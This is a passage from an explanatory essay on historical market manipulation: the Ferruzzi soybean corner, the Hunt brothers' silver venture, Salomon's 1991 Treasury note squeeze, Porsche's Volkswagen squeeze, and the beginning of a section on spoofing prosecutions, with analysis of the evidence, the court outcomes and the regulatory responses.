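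Some of the evidence is weaker. Chicago prices did not collapse when the May contract ended, which Pirrong attributes to fear of a second squeeze in July. Flows were less abnormal in late July than in May. He thinks this is because the emergency order made further deliveries unnecessary. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has much independent support.

### Did Ferruzzi need the soybeans?

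Prices and shipments can show that a corner took place, but the law also requires proof of intent. Pirrong's test for intent is whether the trader's conduct would have made sense if the trader had been unable to influence the price. A company that only needed soybeans would have bought them wherever they were cheapest.

On July 11, soybeans at the Gulf of Mexico cost one cent a bushel more than July futures. To export its Chicago soybeans, Ferruzzi would have had to spend another 36.5 cents a bushel on freight, loading, grading and other expenses, making them 35.5 cents more expensive than soybeans bought at the Gulf. Using them at Central Soya's plant in Decatur, Indiana, would have cost at least 30 cents a bushel more than the plant was offering local sellers. Ferruzzi could have sold its Chicago soybeans and futures, bought the same amount elsewhere, and saved about 5 percent.

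Ferruzzi replied that it was protecting itself against the shortage, which would make the extra cost a sort of insurance premium. Central Soya's plants were in the states where the drought was worst, and the company said it needed secure supplies until the harvest. It also had export contracts with the Soviet Union, and dock strikes in Brazil had increased demand for American soybeans.

That argument has some force, because a processor that runs out of soybeans loses more than the price of the missing soybeans. But Ferruzzi's competitors faced the same shortage, and no other commercial firm held a net long position larger than 0.5 percent of the July contracts. Ferruzzi could also have bought soybeans near its plants, or futures for later delivery. The exchange found that Ferruzzi was bidding well below the market price for cash soybeans while telling regulators that it couldn't get enough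 of them.

The drought and the strikes also do not explain the relative prices. July soybeans rose in price relative to November soybeans, which come from the new crop, but fear of a poor harvest should have raised the November price more. Prices also rose in Chicago relative to New Orleans, but a Brazilian strike should have raised prices most in New Orleans.

Ferruzzi's lawyers also argued that a corner was impossible because 187 to 244 million bushels lay within 350 miles of Chicago in June, about half of them uncommitted. Pirrong answers that even nearby soybeans were expensive to deliver to Chicago. On June 1, soybeans on the Iowa stretch of the Mississippi cost two to five cents a bushel more than in Chicago, and rail freight would have added about 23 cents. Nobody would ship them until the Chicago price had risen by at least 25 cents. These stocks limited how much Ferruzzi could charge,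 but it could still charge more than the competitive price. Pirrong estimates that Ferruzzi raised prices by about 5 percent in May and by as much as 10 percent in July.

No verdict settled whether Ferruzzi had manipulated the market. The exchange dismissed its own charge of manipulation, then settled lesser charges, including attempted manipulation, for the largest fine in its history. In 1995, Judge Norgle adopted a magistrate judge's report and let a class action by futures traders proceed to trial on the manipulation claim. The traders' expert had estimated that the July price was up to $1.13 a bushel too high, but when questioned he could explain the figure only by citing a "massive matrix of information" in his head. Ferruzzi paid $21.5 million to settle that case and admitted no guilt.

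Ferruzzi said the forced sales had caused it heavy losses, so the corner may not have been profitable. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that a group of farmers had sued the exchange for more than $100 million, claiming that its directors had acted to enrich themselves and that the order had cut soybean prices by 20 percent. GAO found that all directors with personal positions in July soybeans had stayed out of the meetings about the order. The exchange won the case in 2002.

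### Other corners, and the ones that failed

Pirrong counts 124 corners and squeezes in the United States from 1867 to 1921, more than two a year on average. Some caused goods to be shipped even farther than Ferruzzi's did. During the cotton corners of 1903 and 1909–10, English spinners shipped cotton from Liverpool to the United States to sell at the inflated price, then shipped it back when the corner was over.

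Factors other than distance can also make delivery expensive. Silver costs little to ship relative to its value, but Pirrong says traders cornered it in 1998 because London could not assay enough metal in time. In 1976, traders with long positions in Maine potatoes leased every railcar on the line that shorts had to use for delivery, and the shorts defaulted.

A trader can also profit from the price drop that a surplus causes. In 1955 and 1956, Vincent Kosuga sold large quantities of onion futures, bought onions and delivered them to Chicago until the price collapsed. At one point, the onions were worth less than their bags. This strategy works best with perishable goods, because buyers cannot store the surplus until prices recover.

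Regulators ended Ferruzzi's corner, but other corners have failed because sellers delivered too much of the commodity. Leiter tried to corner wheat in 1898 but misjudged how much would arrive at the price he was asking. BP made the same mistake with propane in 2004.

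## The Hunt brothers and silver, 1979 to 1980

By the end of 1979, Bunker and Herbert Hunt, sons of the Texas oilman H. L. Hunt, and their partners controlled about 195 million ounces of silver. Emergency rules and new supply worked against the brothers, who were also vulnerable because of their debt.

The Hunt brothers began buying silver in the early 1970s. The economist Jeffrey Williams, who later testified for their defense, explains in *Manipulation on Trial* (1995) that they wanted something like a financial asset that governments could not control. That ruled out Treasury bonds, and US citizens could not own gold bullion in 1973, so the brothers bought silver. By 1974 they had about 50 million ounces. The price climbed above $6 an ounce, then fell back when Mexico sold 55 million ounces.

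### From $9 to $50

*The Silver Crisis of 1980* (1982), a report by the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives the fullest account of the brothers' holdings and debts. In July 1979 the Hunts formed International Metals Investment Co. (IMIC) with two Saudi partners, and by the end of September it had bought futures on about 50 million ounces. Between July 31 and the end of the year, the combined position of Bunker, Herbert and IMIC grew from 123 million to 195 million ounces, while the price rose from about $9 to $34.45. Half the position was in futures. The total position equaled about 15 percent of the world's estimated silver stocks and was more than American industry used in a year.

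The Hunts' advantage was their wealth and the credit it brought them. A $30,000 deposit could hold a contract on more than $170,000 worth of silver. Futures gains are paid daily, so each $1 rise in the price brought the group about $97 million in cash. By the end of 1979, the two brothers had collected about $1.4 billion this way. Their brokers guaranteed their contracts to the clearing houses without asking how much silver they held elsewhere. The Hunts had also bought about 7 percent of one of those brokers, Bache, whose chairman wanted friendly shareholders to help prevent a takeover, according to ThinkAdvisor's *The Silver Crisis* (2009).

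At first, no rule limited the size of the Hunts' silver position. *Speculative Position Limits and Metals* (Berkovitz, 2010) recounts that Congress urged the CFTC in 1974 to regulate silver futures effectively, but a CFTC advisory committee recommended replacing position limits with better surveillance. Silver had no limits until the Chicago Board of Trade adopted one in October 1979. Comex, the main New York silver exchange, followed on January 7, 1980.

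By October 1979, CFTC staff were worried about the buying, and Comex set up a special committee that month. Portland State University's *The Hunt Family Silver Venture*, a timeline based on Williams's book, records that Herbert Hunt told the committee in November that he did not intend to take delivery. But nobody outside the family had complete information. Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker told Congress that until late March 1980 he knew the size of the position only from rumors in the press (Volcker, 1980).

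The rising price hurt even traders who owned silver. Phibro, a subsidiary of the metals company Engelhard, had sold about 12,000 futures contracts to hedge its inventory. Its silver gained value as the price rose, but it had to pay its futures losses in cash and feared it might need another $3 billion. In mid-January it agreed to sell the Hunts 28.5 million ounces at about $36 an ounce, and the Hunts transferred 5,698 of their long contracts to Phibro, which used them to cancel an equal number of its short contracts. The Hunts promised to pay $434 million of the price on March 31.

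Silver passed $50 during trading on January 17 and closed that day at $48.70.

### What brought the price down

Comex limited each trader to 2,000 contracts in total and 500 for delivery in the nearest months, but silver kept rising, gaining about $10 between January 11 and January 17. The Phibro deal reduced the Hunts' futures position but added to their bullion and debts.

The next rule, which limited Comex trading to liquidation from January 21, had a more visible effect. Traders could close positions but not open new ones. The Chicago exchange imposed similar restrictions the next day, and silver fell by about $10, to $34. In a statement printed by The New American (1986), Herbert Hunt complained that the rules had made him "a seller without buyers". The Comex rule also kept out new short sellers, but it removed the buyers whose demand had been pushing the price up. It cannot easily explain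 the second half of the collapse, because silver stayed between $31 and $38.50 for more than six weeks after the first fall.

Higher margins also did not immediately lower the price. On February 4, the deposit on positions as large as the Hunts' doubled at some brokers to $60,000 a contract. But the increase drained the family's cash, and that day a third brother, Lamar, borrowed $50 million to help meet $101 million in margin requirements.

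The SEC staff found that the high price quickly reduced industrial demand and led owners to sell silver they had been holding, though the staff gave no tonnage. Refining fees, an indirect measure of those sales, rose from 10 cents an ounce to $4, according to Portland State University's timeline. Refiners evidently had more scrap than they could easily process, which would also have delayed its arrival in exchange warehouses. When Comex imposed its limit in January, it said the deliverable supply had not yet responded to the price.

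Someone had to buy this silver to keep the price near $35. The Hunts bought a good deal of it, both privately and by taking delivery on their contracts, and increasingly with borrowed money. Their silver-related loans grew from $522 million on January 17 to $1.42 billion on March 27.

Lenders then began to refuse the Hunts credit. Barclays turned down a $100 million loan on March 4, partly because the Federal Reserve had asked banks in October not to finance speculation. Barclays also reasoned that if the Hunts defaulted, selling so much silver would lower the price and leave the loan without enough security. Deutsche Bank refused on March 10, the day silver dropped to $29.75. The price was already falling when the Federal Reserve issued a stricter directive on March 14, but the directive made new loans harder to find.

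By March 17 silver was at $17. The Hunts' brokers did not liquidate their futures until March 27 and 28, so forced sales cannot account for most of the decline, although other traders may have anticipated them. The timing suggests that the liquidation-only rule ended the January peak, and that new supply and weak demand then made the price depend on buyers who were running out of credit. The Hunts missed their first margin calls only after the second fall had begun, and the forced sales came at its end, with silver down from $20 on March 25 to $10.80 on March 27.

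### How a borrowed position fails

A calculation shows why the Hunts needed so much credit. Suppose that when silver was at $34 an ounce, they had $522 million in debt and still held their year-end position of about 97 million ounces in futures and 98 million in bullion. Suppose also that they borrowed to pay every margin call and pledged the bullion as security.

| Silver price | Value of bullion | Debt | Bullion minus debt |
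|---|---|---|---|
| $34.00 | $3.33 billion | $0.52 billion | $2.81 billion |
| $28.00 | $2.74 billion | $1.10 billion | $1.64 billion |
| $22.00 | $2.16 billion | $1.69 billion | $0.47 billion |
| $16.00 | $1.57 billion | $2.27 billion | −$0.70 billion |
| $10.80 | $1.06 billion | $2.77 billion | −$1.71 billion |

Each $1 fall in the silver price adds $97 million to the debt and takes $98 million off the value of the bullion securing it. The bullion stops covering the debt at about $19.60, but a careful lender would stop lending sooner. Bache had lent the Hunts 75 percent of the cost of their first deliveries in 1973, and at that ratio their credit would run out at about $22.40, after silver had fallen by a third. Without the futures, the same bullion would have covered the original debt until silver fell to about $5.30.

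The real Hunts had exchanged some futures for bullion, bought more silver and used other funds, so these thresholds are only rough. But they first missed a large payment on March 13, the week silver fell from $29.75 to $17. IMIC told the broker Merrill Lynch that it could not meet a margin call of about $45 million on time. On March 17 the Hunts told Bache that they lacked the cash for a $44 million call. Both brokers accepted silver instead of cash, and this collateral would also lose value if silver kept falling.

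Exchange rules hid part of the losses. Comex let the price of most contracts fall by no more than $1 an ounce per day, but the contract for immediate delivery had no such limit. By March 14 the gap between their prices was more than $10. IMIC's account at Merrill Lynch had $170 million left at official futures prices, but was $34 million short at the price where silver was actually trading.

On March 25 and 26 the Hunts stopped paying their margin calls. Bache had to keep paying the clearing house $22.5 million a day for them, although its capital at the end of February had exceeded the legal minimum by only $38 million. The Hunts also told Engelhard that they would not make the $434 million payment. Apart from margin calls, they owed about $1.75 billion on their silver.

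### Was it a corner?

In August 1988 a federal jury in New York found three Hunt brothers, IMIC and another investor liable for manipulation, monopolization and conspiracy. The plaintiff, Minpeco, was a Peruvian state-owned company that had sold silver short in October and November 1979. Williams reports that the jury awarded it $65.7 million, which was tripled by law. After earlier settlements were subtracted, the defendants owed just over $132 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Verdict Against Hunts Intact* (1989) reported that the judge rejected a request to overturn the verdict for lack of evidence. Later in 1989, in its own case, the CFTC fined Bunker and Herbert $10 million each and banned them from American commodity markets.

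The best evidence for a corner is the size of the position. According to Berkovitz, at the end of 1979 the Hunts and a group of foreign investors trading through the broker ContiCommodity owned more than half of the deliverable silver in Comex's licensed warehouses. They also held March futures for 122 percent of all the silver stored there. These combined figures are evidence of a corner only if the two groups were acting together, which Herbert Hunt denied. But in March 1980 Bunker Hunt announced a plan for silver-backed bonds whose participants included some of the foreign investors. This suggests that the groups were cooperating by then, though not necessarily while they were buying.

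Minpeco argued that the Hunts took delivery of silver instead of cashing in their profitable futures because they wanted to keep the metal off the market. D Magazine notes that an irrational fondness for silver could also explain this behavior. It is also consistent with the brothers' stated reason for buying silver.

Williams notes that the Hunt case involved many actions and events over many months, whereas an ordinary corner case concerns one long position held unchanged while the price of an expiring contract rises. Williams adds that nobody found incriminating documents, so the economists at the trial had to work out for themselves what the alleged manipulation was. Pirrong also doubts that this was a classic corner, or at least that it was only a corner.

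The refining fee supports their doubts. A short seller could turn scrap into deliverable bars for about $4 an ounce, if a refinery could do the work in time. A shortage of deliverable bars might therefore add several dollars to the price, or more for a while if refineries had long queues. It could not easily explain a rise of $40. Most of the increase had to come from a higher price for silver in any form. Fear of inflation, which was also driving speculation in other commodities, contributed to that, and the Hunts' hoarding may have too.

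The Hunts also bought more metal near the peak, when a cornerer would have taken profits by selling contracts back to the shorts. They bought it below the market price from the short seller who most needed to get out of its position. They may have been trying to support the price, or they may have expected it to keep rising.

Bredin, Potì and Salvador (2023), in *Revisiting the Silver Crisis*, estimated how much different kinds of traders influenced silver prices and found very little manipulation. But they model a manipulator as an irrational trader who expects the opposite of what a rational trader would expect. Someone planning a corner would have rational expectations about its effect on the price, so the result is weak evidence about whether the Hunts manipulated the market.

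*Large Investors, Price Manipulation, and Limits to Arbitrage* (Allen, Litov and Mei, 2004) classifies the episode as a failed corner, meaning that new supply or government action prevented the buyer from gaining control. That seems a reasonable description of the outcome, but it leaves open whether the Hunts intended a corner and how much of the price rise they caused.

### Rules made by interested parties

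The Hunts complained that some of the exchange governors who changed the rules stood to gain from a lower price. Several governors or their employers had large short positions and were facing heavy margin calls. Many of those firms also owned silver, so if the price fell, they would lose on their inventory much of what they gained on futures. But the inventory did not supply cash for margin calls, and by mid-January it no longer covered all their prospective losses. The firms therefore had an interest in stopping the rise even if they were partly hedged.

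The CFTC reviewed the exchanges' conduct and told Congress in 1982 that it had found no evidence proving that any board member had a conflict of interest. Its enforcement staff were still investigating that October. The lack of proof does not settle whether people with such positions should have voted. In the 1989 soybean case, the directors concerned stayed out of the meetings.

On March 26, Comex also changed a rule in the other direction, cutting silver margins by a third at Bache's request. This freed about $80 million for Bache alone. The SEC staff objected that an exchange could use margin rules to help particular firms while weakening protections for the public. Comex had good reason to act against such a concentrated position in January, but a limit adopted before anyone had built such a position would have raised fewer suspicions.

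### What the money could do

The Hunts' fortune eventually protected most of their creditors. Engelhard accepted 8.5 million ounces of silver and a fifth of the brothers' interest in Arctic oil licenses to settle its claim. The family's oil company, Placid, borrowed $1.1 billion from 13 banks and paid off the other silver debts. Volcker said he would not object to the loan as long as the Hunts stopped speculating in commodities. The two brothers lost more than $1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hunt Brothers Accused of Manipulating Silver Futures in ’79 and ’80*. In September 1988, after the verdict and a $600 million tax lien, both filed for bankruptcy.

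In March 1980 the Hunts' fortune was much less useful, because little of it was cash. Estimates for the Placid loan valued Bunker's assets at $2.9 billion, but $1.1 billion of that was his share of the Arctic licenses, which a bank had recently valued at less than a fifth as much. Their wealth had let the Hunts buy an enormous position and borrow against it with little scrutiny, but it could not stop other owners from selling silver or provide a buyer for the Hunts' own. At the January peak their 195 million ounces were worth $9.8 billion on paper, but they could have raised that much only if selling the silver did not lower the price.

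## Squeezes in Treasury notes (1991) and Volkswagen shares (2008)

When silver became expensive, owners sold scrap to refiners, who turned it into bars that shorts could deliver. Shorts in a security can't count on new supply like this, because only the issuer can make more of it. In 1991 the investment bank Salomon Brothers and its customers bought most of a new issue of US Treasury notes. In 2008 the carmaker Porsche tied up most of the voting shares of Volkswagen, a much larger company.

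### The auction of May 22, 1991

The Treasury borrows by auctioning notes and bonds. On May 15, 1991, it announced that it would auction $12.25 billion of two-year notes a week later and deliver them on May 31. Dealers start trading a note in the "when-issued" market as soon as the Treasury announces it. Many sell notes to customers before the auction and expect to buy them there, so they go into the auction with short positions. This early trading helps the Treasury by spreading the sale over more time and giving bidders a price to go by.

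Bidders named the yield they would accept, and a lower yield meant a higher price. The Treasury filled the bids with the lowest yields first, and each winner paid the price it had bid. No bidder could receive more than 35 percent of an issue. If a bidder had already bought more than $200 million in the when-issued market, those notes counted toward the limit.

Just before the auction, the notes were trading at a yield of about 6.83 percent. Paul Mozer, Salomon's head of government trading, submitted bids at 6.81 percent, which Garbade and Keane (2017), in *The Treasury Market Practices Group*, list as follows:

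| Name on the bid | Amount |
|---|---|
| Salomon Brothers | $4.2 billion |
| Quantum Fund, a hedge fund | $4.287 billion |
| Tiger Investments, a hedge fund | $2 billion |
| Other customers | $0.13 billion |

The Treasury filled these bids in full. Bidders at 6.83 percent, the highest yield it accepted, got only 14 percent of what they asked for. Many dealers who needed notes to cover their short positions got far too few.

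Mozer had broken the rules. Tiger had authorized a bid of only $1.5 billion, and Salomon kept the other $500 million. Mozer also failed to report that Salomon had already bought $485 million of the notes. The *Joint Report on the Government Securities Market* (1992), by the Treasury Department, SEC and Federal Reserve Board, puts that purchase at $590 million. Based on the lower figure, Salomon could properly have received at most about $3.8 billion, but it received $4.7 billion.

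Salomon could have come close to the same result honestly. The excess of $900 million was only 7 percent of the issue, Salomon's customers had authorized nearly all the rest, and the 35 percent limit applied to each bidder separately. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the group's bids came to 94 percent of the notes open to competitive bidding. Salomon had also agreed to arrange the financing of Quantum's notes, so on May 31 its financing desk controlled 85 percent of the whole issue.

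### Why Salomon bid in other people's names

False bids had mattered more at earlier auctions, where they helped Salomon get around rationing. In February 1991 it entered three bids for five-year notes at the same yield, each for 35 percent of the issue. One was in its own name and two were in the names of customers who had not authorized them. The Treasury gave everyone who bid at that yield 54 percent of what they had asked for, so Salomon got 57 percent of the issue. A single bid would have brought it 19 percent at that rate, though the rationing would have been less severe without the false bids.

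One of the names Salomon used was Warburg Asset Management. A related firm, S.G. Warburg, had bid in the same auction, and officials wondered whether to count the two as one bidder. In April the Treasury wrote to Warburg Asset Management's parent company about the bids and sent Mozer a copy. Mozer then told his superiors that one of the bids was false. His superiors did not promptly tell the government, and he was still running the desk in May.

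### What scarcity cost the shorts

A short seller who has no notes to deliver can borrow them through a repurchase agreement, or repo. The short seller gives the notes' owner cash as security and earns interest on it until returning the notes. When a note is scarce, its owner can pay less interest. The Los Angeles Times article *Fed Investigating Rumors of 'Squeeze' on Bond Sales* reported in June 1991 that holders of the May notes were paying 1 to 4 percent, when the usual rate was about 5.8 percent. At those rates, a short seller who borrowed $1 million of notes for four weeks would have earned $1,400 to $3,700 less interest than usual.

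A large owner can keep the rate low by lending only some of its notes to shorts and financing the rest at ordinary rates with investors who will not relend them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1992) alleges that Salomon and others agreed to limit the supply in this way during June and July, when they controlled essentially all the notes that shorts could borrow. Salomon settled the case without admitting the allegation.

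The notes also became expensive to buy. Their yield fell to 6.56 percent by May 30, though a general change in interest rates could explain part of that fall. Garbade and Keane find that at one point the notes yielded 0.3 percentage points less than two older notes with similar maturity dates. They also quote a 1996 study by Jordan and Jordan, which found that the notes were overpriced for about six weeks after the auction. Its conservative estimate of the typical overpricing was 5/32 of a percent of face value, or about $1,600 on $1 million of notes. Its more realistic estimate was 8/32 (about $2,500), and on some days the figure was close to 14/32 (about $4,400). *Treasury Auction Bids and the Salomon Squeeze* (Jegadeesh, 1993) found prices significantly above competitive levels for four weeks after the notes were issued, a period that ends at almost the same date as Jordan and Jordan's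 six weeks.

These distortions are small next to the 5 to 10 percent that Pirrong estimates for Ferruzzi's soybeans. One reason may be that shorts in government bonds could deliver late. Futures exchanges fine shorts heavily for late delivery, but the bond and repo markets had no such fines, as Merrick, Naik and Yadav point out in *Strategic Trading Behavior and Price Distortion in a Manipulated Market*. A short who delivered late lost only the interest on the money while waiting to receive it. At 5.8 percent a year, a week's delay cost about 0.11 percent of the value of the notes, so few shorts would have paid much more than that to borrow the notes.

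An overpricing of 8/32 of a percent on the $10.5 billion of notes that Salomon and Quantum held comes to $26 million. The Justice Department made Salomon forfeit $27.5 million for the alleged conspiracy, an amount the department tied to the profits.

### Selling more notes

Dealers complained almost at once. On May 29, two days before the notes were issued, the Treasury alerted the SEC. Salomon hired lawyers to investigate and on August 9 began to admit its false bids. It replaced its chairman and vice chairman and paid $290 million, including $100 million for a victims' fund. The Treasury stopped Salomon from bidding on behalf of customers. According to American Banker, the SEC sued Mozer and a colleague over more than $15 billion of false bids. The newspaper also reported that two other former executives agreed to fines of $75,000 each and short suspensions for failing to act on what they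 knew. Mozer later pleaded guilty to making false statements and spent four months in prison.

None of this ended the squeeze, which faded by itself in late July. The Treasury could have ended it sooner by selling more of the same notes, which it calls reopening the issue. It decided against this because it feared that investors would demand higher yields if they couldn't be sure how much of a note it would sell, that traders would keep asking for reopenings and accuse it of favoritism, and that it would raise cash it didn't need.

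The Treasury changed its policy in January 1992, announcing in the joint report that it would reopen any issue with an "acute, protracted" shortage, whatever the cause. Officials would not have to prove manipulation while a squeeze was going on. The policy also covered squeezes unrelated to bidding, such as the shortage of the two-year notes sold in April 1991, of which no bidder had won an unusual share.

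A manipulator cannot outlast this remedy, because the Treasury can create almost any amount of a note. But officials still have to judge whether a price is distorted, and the manipulator may have taken its profit by the time they act. The policy also favors short sellers, since it limits their losses but not those of buyers. In October 2001, the Treasury sold an extra $6 billion of ten-year notes after the September 11 attacks disrupted deliveries. In Britain, Merrick and colleagues found that the Bank of England ended a 1998 squeeze in government bond futures with a narrow, temporary change in its repo policy.

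After experiments that began in 1992, the Treasury also changed its auctions in 1998 to charge every winner the lowest accepted price. This encourages ordinary bidders to bid more, since they no longer risk paying more than other winners. But it would also have saved Salomon and its customers the roughly $4 million extra they paid to be sure of winning, by bidding 6.81 percent instead of 6.83. The agencies had hoped for an open auction with several rounds, in which dealers with short positions could notice unusual demand and raise their own bids. The Treasury kept sealed bids, so the new format probably does less against squeezes than the reopening policy.

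Other changes made large positions easier to see. Customers who won more than $500 million of notes through a dealer had to confirm their bids in writing by the next morning. The U.S. Treasury also gained the power to make holders of large positions keep records and report them. The Federal Reserve Board had opposed giving it this power, arguing that reopenings would be enough.

Squeezes in Treasury notes continued after 1991. In June 1993 the investment firm Fenchurch held about three quarters of the expiring futures on ten-year notes and most of the notes that were cheapest to deliver. Some traders who had sold the futures had to deliver a different note that cost 5/32 of a percent more. Garbade and Keane also cite a Treasury official who warned in 2006 that questionable trading had increased since late 2004.

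### Porsche's options

Porsche began buying Volkswagen's ordinary shares in 2005, and by October 2008 it owned 42.6 percent of them. It had also bought cash-settled call options. If the share price rose above an agreed level, the banks that sold these options had to pay Porsche in cash rather than deliver shares.

Such options can still take shares off the market. Suppose a bank sells Porsche an option with an agreed price of €100. If the share rises to €200, the bank will owe €100, so it buys a share in advance to cover itself. The bank keeps that share until the option expires, and nobody else can buy it in the meantime. Porsche then collects €100, adds €100 of its own and buys the share for €200 from the bank, which no longer needs it. Porsche has paid €100 for the share, plus the price of the option.

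German law required investors to disclose large holdings of voting shares and of options that gave them the right to acquire such shares. Porsche's options gave it no right to acquire shares, so it could legally keep them secret. Any disclosure of the shares that the banks bought would have shown them as the separate holdings of several banks. In March 2008 Porsche denied planning to raise its stake to 75 percent. Many hedge funds thought Volkswagen's ordinary shares were overpriced and sold them short, often while buying the cheaper, non-voting preference shares.

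On Sunday, October 26, 2008, Porsche announced that it held options on another 31.5 percent of the ordinary shares and was aiming for 75 percent. The state of Lower Saxony owned about 20 percent and did not want to sell, because a stake of that size let it veto important decisions. If the banks held one share for every option, the ownership looked like this:

| Holder | Ordinary shares |
|---|---|
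| Porsche | 42.6% |
| Banks covering Porsche's options | 31.5% |
| Lower Saxony | 20.1% |
| Everyone else | 5.8% |

Short sellers had sold an estimated 38 million Volkswagen ordinary shares, about 12.8 percent of the company's roughly 295 million. They had to buy these shares back, but only 17 million seemed to be available.

That comparison exaggerates the shortage. When a fund borrows a share and sells it, the lender still has a claim to a share and the buyer has one too. Short sales of 12.8 percent therefore leave investors with claims to 112.8 percent of the shares. Porsche, the banks and Lower Saxony accounted for 94.2 percent, which leaves 18.6 percent for everyone else. The short sellers could all have closed their positions if those other investors had sold a little more than two thirds of their holdings. But index funds had to keep their shares, and the others had no reason to sell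 cheaply while short sellers were competing to buy.

Volkswagen shares had closed at about €211 on Friday. They closed at €520 on Monday. On Tuesday they rose above €1,000, briefly making Volkswagen the most valuable company in the world, and closed at €945. If none of the short sellers had bought back any shares by then, they would have lost about €28 billion on paper in two days.

On Wednesday Porsche said it would settle options on up to 5 percent of Volkswagen's shares, which would free the banks to sell the shares they held as a hedge. The price fell 45 percent that day, to €517. New supply had relieved the shortage, as reopening the note would have done in 1991, but this supply came from Porsche, which had created the shortage and could choose when to release shares and how many. Volkswagen could not have stepped in as the Treasury can, because issuing new shares takes weeks and brokers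 wanted more collateral from short sellers within a day. A new issue also normally needs shareholders' approval, and Porsche and Lower Saxony had most of the votes.

### Acquittals and a new disclosure rule

Prosecutors in Stuttgart argued that Porsche had secretly decided on the 75 percent target long before announcing it. They also claimed that Porsche made the October announcement to push up the price of Volkswagen's shares, because it had sold put options and would lose a lot of money if the shares fell. In March 2016 the court acquitted Porsche's former chief executive, Wendelin Wiedeking, and its former finance chief, Holger Härter, of market manipulation.

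Investors who sued Porsche also lost. Several hedge funds that had bet against Volkswagen through swaps linked to its share price sued in New York, but in 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the matter was too foreign for American securities law to apply. In 2022 a court in Celle, Germany, ruled for Porsche in a model case that combined many German claims.

The acquittals suggest a gap in the law rather than a harmless squeeze, since a company could build up a claim on nearly a third of another company's shares without telling anyone. Germany closed this gap in 2012 by extending its disclosure rules to cash-settled options. Disclosure would have warned the short sellers, but it would not have stopped Porsche from buying. Debt stopped Porsche, which, like the Hunts, had borrowed heavily for its purchases and had to give up its takeover plan in 2009. Volkswagen eventually bought Porsche's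 car business instead.

### Older corners and the fear of another

The rise and fall of Volkswagen's share price resemble those in much older corners. For the 2004 draft of their study of corners between 1863 and 1980, Allen and colleagues took corners from a published chronology of the stock market, dropped those they couldn't confirm elsewhere, and collected daily prices from old newspapers. This left fourteen corners, with twelve in stocks, one in gold coin and the Hunts' in silver. They count ten as successful.

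| Period | Average daily return | Daily volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Before the corner | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| The run-up: ten days before, and the day itself | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Ten days after | −2.9% | 6.3% |

Trading could also nearly stop. Average volume in Northern Pacific railroad shares fell from about 119,000 a day before the 1901 corner to 980 a day afterward.

These averages probably exaggerate what a typical corner does to prices. The sample includes only corners famous enough to appear in at least two histories, and those tend to be the ones with the wildest prices. It leaves out small squeezes and corners that nobody noticed. It also leaves out the days after the Stutz Motor and Piggly Wiggly corners, because the exchange had stopped trading in both stocks. By the study's standards, the Salomon squeeze would hardly show up in the price.

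The risk of a corner may also affect prices even when no corner happens, because it can deter the short sellers who normally help to correct a price that is too high. Short sellers have to provide more collateral when the price rises. The lender of the shares can also ask for them back at any time, and a lender working with the manipulator will ask at the worst moment. Suppose a fund had sold Volkswagen shares short at €211, sure that they were worth €150. It would have made €61 a share if the price had fallen to €150, but lost €734 a share if a squeeze had forced it to buy at €945. It should have expected to lose money if the chance of a squeeze was more than about 8 percent, even though the shares were overpriced by 40 percent.

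The version of the study published in 2006 includes a formal model of this. Quinn (2016), in *Squeezing the Bears*, looked for the effect in British bicycle shares, which rose by more than 200 percent in early 1896 and had fallen 76 percent from their peak by the end of 1898. Traders could sell these shares short without borrowing them first, and the financial press repeatedly called them overpriced. Yet newspapers did not recommend short selling, and at least one warned against it because of the danger of a corner. Three corners took place in 1896 and 1897, and two of them caused heavy losses. Share prices across the industry tended to do better after those two, and shares in the companies easiest to corner fell furthest in the crash, even after Quinn allowed for differences in the companies' performance.

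Three corners are a small sample, and companies whose shares were easy to corner may have been overpriced for other reasons, such as aggressive promotion. Still, the agencies that investigated Salomon had the same worry about Treasury notes. If dealers became afraid to sell notes short before an auction, the government would find it harder to sell its debt, and an increase of only 0.01 percentage points in its borrowing costs would cost taxpayers more than $300 million a year. A promise to reopen scarce issues reduces that fear because dealers know the Treasury can supply the notes, an assurance that short sellers of company shares don't have.

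## Spoofing prosecutions, from Coscia to JPMorgan

A spoofer posts large orders to buy or sell, waits for other traders to react, and cancels the orders before anyone fills them. This doesn't require owning anything scarce, whereas Ferruzzi, the Hunts and Porsche all had to buy or tie up a large share of something that short sellers needed.

### How a false order moves a price

Standing orders can move a price because other traders use them to guess where it will go next. When sellers are offering many more contracts than buyers are bidding for, the price is more likely to fall than rise, and many trading programs act on this. On an anonymous exchange, other traders can't tell false orders from real ones.

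Suppose gold futures trade in steps of ten cents an ounce and each contract covers 100 ounces. A spoofer wants to buy five contracts at $1,300.00, the highest price anyone is bidding. The spoofer posts a real order for five at that price, then offers 180 contracts for sale, hoping nobody will buy them.

| Price per ounce | Before | With the spoofer's orders |
|---|---|---|
| $1,300.30 | 30 for sale | 90 for sale |
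| $1,300.20 | 30 for sale | 90 for sale |
| $1,300.10 | 20 for sale | 80 for sale |
| $1,300.00 | 20 wanted | 25 wanted |
| $1,299.90 | 30 wanted | 30 wanted |
| $1,299.80 | 30 wanted | 30 wanted |

The two sides were equal at first, but the contracts for sale now outnumber the contracts wanted by three to one. Sellers see a long queue at $1,300.10 and have reason to expect the price to fall, so some accept $1,300.00 at once. When they have sold 25 contracts, the spoofer has bought its five. It then cancels the false orders, offers its five contracts at $1,300.10 and posts large false orders to buy. Other traders hurry to buy, and the spoofer makes $10 a contract, or $50 in total. An honest trader in a hurry would have bought at $1,300.10, sold at $1,300.00 and lost $50.

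Spoofers risk having their false orders filled. If other traders bought all 180 contracts, each $1 rise in the price of gold would cost the spoofer $18,000. Spoofers therefore cancel quickly or keep their false orders a few steps away from the best price.

Spoofing works only while most displayed orders are genuine, because otherwise traders would ignore them all. In *Spoofing in Equilibrium*, Williams and Skrzypacz used a model to show that spoofing can persist even when everyone knows some orders are false. Other traders cannot tell which orders to ignore, just as they cannot identify Pirrong's hidden cornerer. In the model, spoofing widens spreads and makes prices slower to reflect information, so it also harms people who never trade with a spoofer.

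### Michael Coscia and the intent to cancel

In 2010 Congress banned spoofing in futures markets, defining it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution." Intent matters because cancelling is normal. High-frequency traders cancel about 98 percent of their orders, mostly because prices have changed. Prosecutors have to prove that a trader placed an order already intending to cancel it, but not that the order moved the price.

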